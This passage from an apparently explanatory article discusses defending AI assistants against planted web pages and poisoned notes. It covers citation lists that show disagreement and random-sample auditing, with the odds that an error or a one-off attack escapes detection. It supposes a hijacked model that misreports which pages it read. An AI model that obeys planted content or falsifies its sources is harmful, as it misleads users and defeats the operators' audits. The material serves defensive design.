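Other evidence suggests that people check more often than Pew's 1% implies. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior*, users opened a second source to verify the information in 38% of sessions with an AI summary. They also read further down the summary on subjects such as health and finance. Both findings can be true because users can verify an answer with a forum or video that the summary didn't cite. Checking an uncited source may even be better when an attacker wrote the cited page. Still, users didn't open a second source in most of those sessions, and younger and more digitally skilled users were more likely to treat the AI's answer as final.

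If an attacker planted the page an answer came from, a user who follows the link will see the answer confirmed. A list of links therefore helps most when it also shows disagreement. For the grant deadline, the assistant could write "7 of 10 pages give 14 May; 2 give 30 May" and link to both groups, so that a user can notice the conflict without opening any pages. ReliabilityRAG already identifies the documents that contradict the majority, so a designer could display them instead of only discarding them. The harness should build the list from its own record of what the agent read, because a hijacked model could omit the page that contained the attack or cite a reputable page it never opened.

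### Checking a random sample

Since most users won't check most answers, the operator can have an auditor check a random sample. Suppose the auditor checks each answer with probability *q*, independently of the others, and recognises every error. If a persistent error affects one answer after another, the chance that the auditor first catches it at the *n*th affected answer is (1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1) × *q*. The auditor catches it after an average of 1/*q* affected answers, which is 50 if the auditor checks 2% of answers.

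| Share of answers checked | Affected answers until the first catch, on average | Affected answers until a 95% chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 2% | 50 | 149 |
| 5% | 20 | 59 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |

Only affected answers count towards these totals, so the time needed to catch an error depends on how often it occurs. If a planted product page corrupts 100 answers a day, a 2% audit will find the error after about half a day on average. A false note in a customer's file might affect only one refund a month, and the same audit would then take more than four years on average. The shop would do better to check new notes when the agent writes them, before they can affect any refunds.

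An audit is even less effective against an attack on a single decision. A supplier who needs to win one contract has a 98% chance of escaping a 2% audit. The operator can check every decision above a certain value and a random sample of the rest. The harness should choose the sample after the agent has answered, so that neither the agent nor an attacker can predict which answers it will include.

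Auditors also miss errors. If they have an independent 30% chance of recognising each wrong answer they check, the average number of affected answers at a 2% audit rate rises from 50 to about 167. If they cannot recognise a certain kind of error, more checking won't find it, just as more frequent proof tests don't find faults outside their coverage. Auditors also need evidence that the attacker could not have written. To check whether a vase arrived broken, an auditor might ask the courier for the delivery photo.

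When an audit finds a wrong answer, the operator still has to trace its cause and repair the other answers it affected. If an auditor who recognises every error checks 300 randomly chosen answers and finds no errors, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all answers are wrong.
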